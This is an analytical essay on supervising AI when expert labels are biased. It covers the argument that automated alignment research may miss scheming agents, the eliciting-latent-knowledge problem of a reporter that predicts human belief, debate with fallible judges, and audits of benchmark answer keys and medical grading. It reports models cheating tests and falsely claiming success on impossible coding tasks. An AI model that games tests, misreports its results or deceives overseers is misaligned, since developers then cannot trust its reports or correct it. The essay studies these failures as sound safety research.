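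One study looked for signs of a shortage of expert time in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with detected AI use, and to 46% for other changes. This could mean that people read less closely, or that more of the code is routine. The share of changes without detected AI use that got at least one human review stayed at about 80%, even as comments per line fell.

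Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it at short notice. Without AI help, the contributors must explain how it works and why they built it that way, though they needn't explain why a trained model behaves as it does. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show they understand it.

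Like an expert anchor, the audits take a lot of time to examine a small sample. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is $1 - (1 - f)^n$. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5% would. Random audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding but will often miss a rare one, and Bodkin and colleagues propose letting auditors choose some cases by warning signs rather than at random.

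Nobody has piloted the audits yet. Even if they work, a pass would show that the contributors understand their work about as well as the auditors do, but their judgement of it could be wrong if both groups share a misconception. The audits could still make expert labels more trustworthy by identifying reviewers who approve work they haven't understood.

All of these proposals assume that somebody with enough time can judge at least part of the work. On some tasks more time may not help, and careful labels would then have much the same bias as quick ones. Shlegeris concedes that some actions are so subtle that reviewing one would cost more than the AI project's whole budget. For those, he writes, being unable to afford the review is no different from being unable to do it "even with infinite budget".

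## Oversight where no expert can judge reliably

Giving experts more time doesn't help with a question they would still get wrong after years of work. Such questions may become more common. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, but people's ability to reliably evaluate tasks doesn't improve with them.

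Statistical correction can't make up for this, because more expert labels bring the corrected estimate closer to $\bar{E}$ but don't measure the experts' average error, $\bar{E} - \bar{T}$. On tasks that nobody judges reliably, no adjudicator could measure that error either.

### An argument from safety research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI safety research is full of such tasks. They examine a plan to have AI agents take over much of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Each generation of agents would help people assess the next one. The assessment would give a probability that the new agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

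They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks".
2. On these tasks, human approval doesn't show that the work is correct. Agents trained on approval will make systematic errors, and human reviewers will tend to miss them.
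3. Safety assessments depend on such tasks.
4. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose the errors that reviewers miss. In safety research, an error could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds it.
5. Automated safety research could therefore produce a convincing assessment that is catastrophically wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

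Vague criteria alone don't make a task hard to supervise. Few people could write down rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but nearly everyone can recognise one. A harder case is a researcher who trains a small model to deceive people and then finds a way to detect the deception. Experts may disagree about how much this experiment reveals about a far more capable agent, and no rulebook settles the matter. Yet their verdict can be wrong in a way that a panel's verdict on rudeness perhaps can't, because the capable agent either is scheming or isn't.

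Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether as evidence that expert judgement can fail in this way. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that this medium carried light, and they abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistake for decades, but one example can't show how often this happens, and physicists could use an experiment to correct theirs.

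Safety researchers most want to know whether an advanced agent would do serious harm, but they can't give it the chance and wait to see what it does. They rely instead on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and inspections of a model's internal workings, and someone then has to judge what the results imply.

The fourth premise seems to me the most open to dispute, because developers do get some feedback. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. Developers can learn from these failures and improve their methods. The argument holds only if, at some point, those lessons stop applying and the next failure is too serious to recover from. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect such a point but no evidence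 of where it lies.

They also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training on reviewers' approval tends to leave the mistakes they overlook, including some they never thought to look for. For instance, an agent might make a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

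Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Evaluators could measure these rates because they knew the tasks had no honest solution. On a task where nobody knows the answer, they could measure only how often experts approve.

### Evidence that fails together

An assessment can be badly wrong even if reviewers judge every piece of research correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same false theory of how AI agents behave, they all fail at once.

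Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as probable if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming agent would produce these results as readily as a harmless one. The odds against scheming are then

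$$\frac{1}{0.9/1{,}024 + 0.1} \approx 9.9$$

and the probability of scheming is about 9%, some ninety times higher. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 9%.

An expert anchor wouldn't reveal this problem. It can estimate what share of an agent's papers experts consider sound, but the safety assessment depends on whether the unsound ones would fail together. The same share could result from scattered mistakes that hardly affect the conclusion or from one wrong assumption on which the whole conclusion depends.

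Some connections between papers are easy to find, such as a shared technique. Others come from agents that had the same training data, or from reviewers with the same biases. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from safety engineering, where researchers have proposed drawing networks that show how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also consider having an agent pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to understand. But people would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

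### Reporting the truth or predicting the verdict

Human labels can also fail to distinguish a model that reports what it knows from one that predicts what a person would conclude. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the difference with an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates the machinery to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

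To predict the picture correctly after tampering, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so in some sense it contains the information people want. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using people's answers as the training labels.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator works out what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe. If a thief has taken the diamond but the camera still shows it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

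Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions and people label 20 of them wrongly, while the predictor's internal state contains the right answer to all 1,000. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, and the direct translator matches 980. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore favours the human simulator. A bias-corrected evaluation that used the same people as its experts would favour it too, because its estimates would converge to 100% for the simulator and 98% for the translator.

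If people answer every training question correctly, both reporters score 100%, so the labels still can't distinguish them. They differ only later, on questions that people would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider this the deeper problem, because the kind of solution the training method tends to find then determines which reporter it produces.

Labels based on what happened would be more useful, and people can create some of them. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera on purpose and record the truth. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of and the operator exploits one, an observer who thinks of only three others will see nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer will then contradict the operator's label.

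But a reporter could also simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would pass this test and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to use AI to improve human understanding, and for each they find a similar reporter that the method would not rule out.

They are more optimistic about mistakes in the labels themselves. A developer could penalise a reporter only when people are confident that its answer is wrong, train another model to point out how people might be mistaken, and recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter. They think an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable for questions chosen this way. This doesn't conflict with Bowkis and colleagues, because it leaves out the questions on which people can't be confident, which are the hard-to-supervise ones.

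Their method is to look for any plausible case in which a training strategy would fail, so a counterexample doesn't show that the failure is likely. A comment under *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye et al)* raises this objection to a similar argument. The commenter writes that rewards strengthen some of a model's internal computations, and that training with an imperfect reward won't necessarily produce a model that exploits it. This is a fair objection to treating the human simulator as inevitable, but it doesn't give developers a way to check which reporter they have.

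Researchers have since tried other ways to tell the two apart. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could defeat this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations a person would find possible. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) describes a search for patterns in a model's internal activity that indicate the truth even when the model's answers are false. But a pattern that seems to mean "there is a diamond" might actually mean "a human would think there is a diamond", as Christiano and colleagues had pointed out in 2021.

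### Debate with a judge who makes mistakes

Debate is a proposal for supervising answers that people couldn't check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a claim, and each can point out weak steps in the other's argument. They continue until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to judge.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) work through an example debate between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it, and she says that two thirds of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misrepresented at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, which gives him at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1 in 4 chance of finding one she misrepresented. The debate then moves on to the paper he picked.

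This saves a lot of human effort. With three levels of argument and 99 sub-claims at each level, there are 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Under the protocol's rules, if Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim at each level, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a false one. About 300 runs of the debate would expose Alice 99% of the time, and each run needs only one human verdict.

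But those verdicts have to be right. If experts in the field all accept the same false papers, none of the 300 runs will expose her. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat the human judgements as defining what is correct, which again assumes E = T.

Hilton and Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), try to relax this assumption. Geoffrey Irving, who is also an author of the 2026 argument about safety research, was among the researchers who proposed debate in 2018. He and Hilton treat the human judge as a noisy oracle, a source that answers any question but may give different answers on different occasions. Random errors aren't a serious problem, since the protocol can ask enough questions for them to average out. For systematic errors, they assume that the judge is wrong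 on no more than a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming which ones:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}(\text{the judge is wrong about } x) \le \varepsilon$$

Here μ is a distribution, meaning a rule for how often each question x comes up.

They then let Bob choose a set of questions, making up no more than a fraction ε of the total, on which he can replace the judge's answer with any other whenever the debate consults the judge. This lets him put the judge's errors wherever they would hurt Alice most. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

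Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. Alice's case rests on 99 of these questions, and she needs a majority of the answers to support her. If 66 do, Bob would have to change 17 to defeat her, which is more than he is allowed. If only 50 do, he can defeat her by changing one. Alice also loses if she needs five particular answers to be right, even if all five are. The rule protects against a mistaken judge, but it prevents Alice from successfully defending true claims that depend on a few crucial judgements.

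Bob can't write out his whole set in practice because there are too many possible questions. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it arises. The copy returns to its saved state after every answer, so it can't change its choices as the debate develops, and sampling random questions from μ tests whether it replaces too many. The copy might have to work out a great deal in advance, which they leave as an open problem.

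### Which questions the error rate describes

The assumption about ε means little unless it specifies which questions it covers. Hilton and Irving distinguish the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters put to them. Debaters might steer towards unusual questions, and people's mistakes might be concentrated there. A judge who is wrong about 1% of the questions people normally face could then be wrong about every question in a debate.

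Limiting how far the two distributions can differ would restore some protection. If no question is more than k times as common in debates as in ordinary life, the judge's error rate in debates is at most kε. With ε at 1% and k at 20, the judge could be wrong about up to 20% of the questions. With k at 100, the bound rises to 100% and gives no protection.

Evaluators face the same problem when they measure experts' accuracy on one set of items and apply it to another. Developers may not know the natural distribution of questions, but they can observe which questions their debaters produce and could draw a random sample of them for closer study. On either set of questions, developers are still assuming that people are wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time.

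In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known true answers to compare with the human ones. Irving replied that for some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time would give more accurate answers, and comparing these with ordinary answers would provide some information about ε. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful results and then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

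I think neither reply answers the objection. The comparison with a larger team is a form of adjudication, so it misses any mistake the larger team shares. It is most useful where the problem with oversight is a shortage of expert time. Developers who tune ε by results learn how much error a useful debate can tolerate, but not how much error the judges make. If debates stop being useful once ε goes above 2% and judges are wrong 5% of the time, tuning will settle near 2% and the method's guarantee won't hold.

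The comments also include an analogy that suggests the rule may be too strict. The analogy is a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, with errors counted over all possible programs. If Bob chooses his set after seeing the program, he can replace every answer relevant to it, because those answers are a tiny share of the total. Alice could then win only if she had her own proof. Any sufficiently specialised question might have the same problem, and many of the questions on which people most want AI help are specialised.

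Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a large computation that consults people at many points. He argues that systematic bias in people's answers could make the result unsafe even if the computation were run in full, with people answering every question. Perfectly trained debaters would then reach the same unsafe result with less work.

### What the alternatives take on trust

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for hard-to-supervise tasks, where approval is an unreliable guide. Developers can break a task into parts that people can judge, which is also the idea behind debate, or they can train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that theoretical work on such oversight generally assumes there is a way to certify whether the AI's answer is correct. In practice, people provide part of that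 certification.

When a task is broken up, people still have to judge the parts. The question of whether an agent is safe might lead to the smaller question of how relevant one experiment is, which also takes judgement and on which experts can disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think that decomposition is still useful if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but whether they do in safety research is an open question. In an early test that Zhang and colleagues describe, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

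Someone also has to combine the parts into an overall judgment. Debate typically treats an argument as a chain of deductions, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right. But a safety assessment combines uncertain and connected pieces of evidence, as in the example of the ten papers, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods don't handle such evidence well.

Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes in checking. In their method, a person accepts a claim from a language model after it passes enough small checks, such as randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. They prove limits on how often a person will accept a false claim, whatever the model does. But to apply the proof, the user must supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out a check. More checks also give a true claim more chances to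 fail. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, the proof guarantees only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that a true claim will be accepted after 20 checks.

Training on easier tasks requires less human judgement of the hard task, but people still have to decide that the easier one is a good substitute. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent may learn to predict the results of poor tests. Someone also has to evaluate the agent's experiments to find out whether the skill carried over, and that is the task people couldn't do reliably. A good enough theory of how training generalises would avoid this circularity, but researchers don't have one yet.

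In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers should study the supervisors more closely, and they list biased judgement and limited expertise among the bottlenecks. Such studies need questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists can judge but novices can't, or research problems that scientists solved after the agent's training cutoff.

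*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge. The experimenters recorded the judges' beliefs before each debate to separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew. The reported improvement in human judges is a reason to think that ε isn't fixed and that a good protocol can reduce it. But the experiment could detect an improvement only because scientists had already established the answers. Applying the result to questions that experts can't judge reliably means assuming that people and debaters will behave in much the same way there.

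## How often expert labels are wrong, and whether experts err together

Statistical models of expert error work well if experts rarely make mistakes and rarely make the same ones, but the models can leave most of the bias in place if mistakes are common and shared.

It is hard to tell which of these is true, because checking an expert's verdict requires a more reliable one. The largest recent source of evidence is a series of re-examinations of AI benchmarks, which are standard tests whose answers experts wrote or approved.

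### Mistakes in answer keys

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog lists 135 corrections and 12 removals, which implies a total of 350 problems, but it doesn't separate wrong answers from faulty questions.

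SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix bugs in real software, and automated tests decide whether the fix works. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests fail any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions.

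OpenAI chose those 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% (82 problems) can't be applied to all 500. Those 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are also flawed.

OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The audit didn't look closely at tasks the filter had passed, so it may have missed some flaws. But the engineers could read the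 filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have raised their count.

Some of these tests reject correct fixes, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named the second problem as the most common issue in 9.4% of all tasks.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked 321 chemistry and biology questions with one of those tools and some outside experts. The Decoder reported that nearly 29% of the answers were wrong (*Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that published research supported only about half of the answers, and that about 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers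 responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with the answer key about 18% of the time, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed the whole exam. They approved 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the repairs only fixed the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of the 73% of questions that were repaired or left unsettled had wrong answers.

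One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often drafts are accepted if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because chips introduce small rounding differences. The reviewers changed this to exactly 100%, which is correct for the algorithm as defined, though the question's author could reply that rounding does occur on real chips.

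On text questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Part of that gain may be circular, because the team used leading models' answers to find suspect questions and to check repairs. Across all the text questions, the seven reported models each gained about 8 to 12 points, and none overtook another. This fits the earlier calculation for comparing systems, in which labelling errors that affect every system alike distort the scores more than the ranking.

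| Benchmark | What the reviewers examined | How they chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 problems | Whole set | Errors addressed in 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems | A model often failed them | 59.4% of the 138 flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks | A filter flagged them | 27.4% to 34.1% of the 731 broken |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 321 questions | Text-only chemistry and biology | About 29% contradicted by published research |
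| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | Whole set | 27% approved unchanged |

### Why these rates are probably too high for an anchor

None of these reviewers drew a random sample, and even the reviews of whole benchmarks may overstate how often experts are wrong, because the way people build hard benchmarks tends to collect errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the exam, reports that the organisers rejected any question that leading models answered correctly. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions.

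If each attempt were a separate question and 3% of them, or 2,100, had a wrong answer in the key, nearly all 2,100 would pass the filter, because a model that answered one correctly would be marked wrong. They would then make up 2,100/13,000, or 16%, of the questions sent to human reviewers. The Decoder notes that those reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

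Error rates are lower on ordinary material. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams and found wrong answer keys for two of 73 multiple-choice questions. But it rechecked only the questions that at most one model had answered correctly, so it would have missed any wrong key that two or more models agreed with. In *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), experts' labels for the names of people, places and organisations in news articles had an error rate of 5.5% when compared with a corrected version.

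An answer key also differs from a panel's verdict because one person usually writes the key, before any AI system has answered the question. Programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check their own changes and had no reason to allow for other solutions. A panel grading an AI system's answer can at least read it and notice a method that nobody had thought of.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that its mathematicians had to write out a full solution to each of their problems, and several found that their original answer was wrong. Others changed their answers after reading the models' replies. The experts could correct these mistakes themselves once they had a reason to look again, and they might not have made them on a panel. So the benchmark audits show that expert review can leave many errors in place, but they don't provide an error rate that an evaluator could put into a formula.

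### Inconsistency, disagreement and common error

Three different things can make an expert's label wrong. The expert may have a lapse and would answer differently tomorrow. The expert may have a settled opinion that colleagues don't share. Or all the experts may be wrong together. Suppose doctors grade the severity of disease in a set of images on a numerical scale. The grade that doctor i gives image j on occasion t is then

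$$E_{ijt} = T_j + b_j + d_{ij} + w_{ijt}$$

where $T_j$ is the true severity, $b_j$ is the error common to all the doctors, $d_{ij}$ is this doctor's stable departure from the others, and $w_{ijt}$ is the lapse on that occasion.

If one doctor grades the same image twice, the difference between the grades is

$$E_{ij1} - E_{ij2} = w_{ij1} - w_{ij2}$$

which shows only the lapses. If two doctors grade the same image once each, the difference is

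$$E_{1j1} - E_{2j1} = (d_{1j} - d_{2j}) + (w_{1j1} - w_{2j1})$$

which adds their settled disagreement. The common error $b_j$ drops out of both, because it is the same in every grade. A thousand doctors could grade each image ten times, and the comparisons would still contain no information about it. To find it, someone has to compare the grades with a measurement of $T_j$ that doesn't share the doctors' error.

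Pathologists' diagnoses of skin biopsies show how often experts can disagree with their own earlier judgments and with a consensus of experienced colleagues. In *Pathologists' Diagnosis of Invasive Melanoma and Melanocytic Proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 187 American pathologists sorted biopsies into five classes, from harmless moles to advanced melanoma. Many of them saw the same slides again at least eight months later. They repeated a diagnosis of the most serious class 83% of the time, but a diagnosis of the second-lowest class only 35% of the time. Their diagnoses matched the consensus on 72% of cases in the most serious class and 25% of cases in the second-lowest. An overall error rate would hide this difference between classes.

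Scientific reviewers often disagree too. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), so the real committees still disagreed 60–70% as often as they would have by chance.

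These figures combine lapses with settled disagreement, and they don't show whether either committee picked the better papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, compared the reviewers' scores with citations, a measure the reviewers had no part in. Among accepted papers, quality scores did not correlate with the number of citations seven years later, which a comparison between the two committees could not have shown. However, citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers differ less in quality than submissions as a whole, which makes any correlation harder to see.

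### What careful graders missed in retinal images

Adjudication can reveal some of the errors that experts share. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause et al., 2018), retinal specialists separately graded photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

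A majority vote of ophthalmologists missed 16% of the cases that the consensus reached by discussion rated as at least moderate disease. When the vote and the consensus differed, the most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (36%), followed by mistaking a flaw in the image for disease or the reverse (20%). Errors such as missed microaneurysms are systematic, because they all lean towards missing disease.

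The study's algorithm detected 97% of the cases the specialists found after discussion. An evaluator who used the ophthalmologists' majority vote as an anchor would have counted some of those detections as false alarms.

The specialists were still looking at the same photographs and had much the same training. Discussion will not reveal a kind of damage that doesn't show in a photograph or that their profession doesn't yet recognise.

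### How patients' pain exposed a gap in radiologists' grades

A study of knee X-rays used a measure that doesn't come from radiologists, the patient's pain. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint, on the 1957 Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, describe the relationship between X-ray evidence and pain as weak, and suggest that researchers may have left out the features that best identify painful knees.

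In the United States, Black patients and patients with lower incomes or less education report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation was that something outside the knee, such as stress, caused the extra pain. The computer scientist Jure Leskovec and colleagues at four universities tested this explanation, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

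They trained a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray, the pain score the patient had reported for that knee. Most medical image models learn to reproduce doctors' grades, but this one could learn to use any feature of the image that correlated with pain, whether or not radiologists pay attention to it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a survey of the field, reports that the study used data from 2,877 people for training and another 1,295 for the final test.

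The researchers then compared average pain in two groups of patients, before and after adjusting for severity. If a measure of severity captures what makes one group's knees hurt more, adjusting for it should shrink the gap in pain. Adjusting for radiologists' grades shrank the gap between Black patients and others by 9% (95% interval, 3% to 16%), while adjusting for the network's predictions shrank it by 43%. The results for income and education were similar.

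The network's only input was the X-ray, so the image must have contained information about pain that the grades left out. The grading scale itself may omit this information, in which case the radiologists could have applied it perfectly and agreed on every knee, and their grades would still have left it out.

Suppose an evaluator had treated the network as a cheap judge and radiologists as the expert anchor. On an invented 100-point scale of severity, let the network rate Black patients' knees at 50 on average and other patients' knees at 40, while radiologists' grades, converted to the same scale, average 44 and 42. The mean of E − J on a random anchor is about −6 in the first group and +2 in the second. The corrected estimates are therefore

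$$50 - 6 = 44 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 40 + 2 = 42$$

and a ten-point difference in severity has become a two-point difference. Most of the extra pain would again seem to come from outside the knee. The correction would have removed a true finding.

The mistake could also have affected treatment, because doctors consider severity when deciding who should have a knee replacement. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the study as an example of an algorithm that researchers built to remedy a health disparity, whereas most of the literature is about the risk that algorithms will create one.

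Treating the Kellgren–Lawrence protocol as the target would make the radiologists right by definition, but it wouldn't help a doctor who wants to know whether something in the knee is causing the pain.

Reported pain also has errors, because pain varies from day to day and people differ in how readily they report it. It was useful here because radiologists' habits don't affect what patients report, so it was unlikely to share the radiologists' errors.

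A more serious objection is that the network might have detected signs of a patient's social group in the image, such as differences between clinics' equipment, and used them to predict pain. The 43% would then overstate how much of the gap comes from the knee. Networks trained without Black patients explained less of the racial gap. That could mean a network needs varied examples to learn what painful knees look like, or to learn the link between group and pain.

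### Measurements of shared mistakes

The knee study shows a common error but doesn't measure how often experts err on the same items. Direct measurements of that are rarer, and most are of crowdworkers or language models.

Merdjanovska and colleagues made one such measurement on their news articles, where crowdworkers had also labelled the names. The crowdworkers' majority vote had an error rate of 36.6%. The researchers then built an ideal combination, which used the corrected labels to pick the right answer whenever at least one worker had given it. Its error rate was still 15.3%, all from cases where no worker had given the right answer. Some of these failures would happen by chance if each worker missed many names, so 15.3% is an upper limit on how much the workers erred together because of something about the text.

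The same study suggests that expert mistakes follow patterns. A model trained on the corrected labels scored 94.0 out of 100 on a clean test, and one trained on the experts' original labels scored 89.8. The researchers also trained a model on labels with artificial errors, which had about the same error rate and the same tendency to confuse one category with another, but were placed at random. That model scored 93.7. The random errors had little effect on training, but the model trained on the experts' labels learned to repeat their mistakes. About three quarters of the expert errors gave a name the wrong type, such as calling an organisation a place.

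This is evidence of systematic error in one set of expert labels. It doesn't show that a second team would have made the same mistakes, although one with the same guidelines might well have.

All 82 of the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified had got past three engineers, which could be because experts err together or because the engineers made independent mistakes. Suppose each engineer independently overlooks 40% of flawed problems, and one objection is enough to exclude a problem. All three would then overlook 0.4³ = 6.4% of the flawed problems. If 1,000 of the original 1,699 problems were flawed, about 64 would get through by chance. Telling the two explanations apart would require each engineer's individual verdicts as well as the later audit.

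The evidence that language models err together is clearer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. It was therefore not unusual that the three models in the earlier example missed the same toxic responses.

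An evaluator who uses a judge also needs to know how often experts and models make the same mistake. I know of no study that measures this across a large set of expert verdicts with independently established answers, but there are individual cases. In Humanity's Last Exam, the answer key gave one hour as the time a single-dose glass ampoule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official American standard as allowing one hour for vials but requiring immediate use for ampoules.

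FutureHouse also found a misleading presentation slide that it suggested had caused the question writer's error. It noted that AI research tools often reach the same wrong answer from the slide. If an expert and a judge both relied on that slide, the anchor would not reveal the mistake.

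## Judging work that is better than the judge's own

An expert fooled by a misleading slide can still look up the official standard, but experts have nothing similar to check when they make mistakes because a task is too hard for them. On some tasks, language models already make fewer mistakes than the experts who would grade them.

BrainBench, a test of neuroscience forecasting, is an early case in which the truth was known. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with the result changed. Test-takers picked the version they thought had the real result. Over 200 such pairs, 171 neuroscientists chose correctly 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% counting only answers from the most expert fifth for each item. Fifteen language models averaged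 81.4%. A model's choice was the version whose words it gave higher probabilities.

The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, which suggests they also drew on the background and methods. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

Now suppose that nobody knew which results were real, and an evaluator used the experts' own choices as the anchor. A model's choice would then count as correct whenever the expert had made the same one. If the experts' mistakes and the model's are unrelated, the share of matching choices is

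$$0.814 \times 0.634 + 0.186 \times 0.366 \approx 0.584$$

The corrected estimate would settle on 58% for models that are right 81% of the time. Other systems would fare as follows:

| System | True accuracy | What the corrected estimate converges to |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the experts | 63.4% | 100% |
| A flawless system | 100% | 63.4% |
| The language models | 81.4% | 58.4% |
| A second expert with unrelated mistakes | 63.4% | 53.6% |

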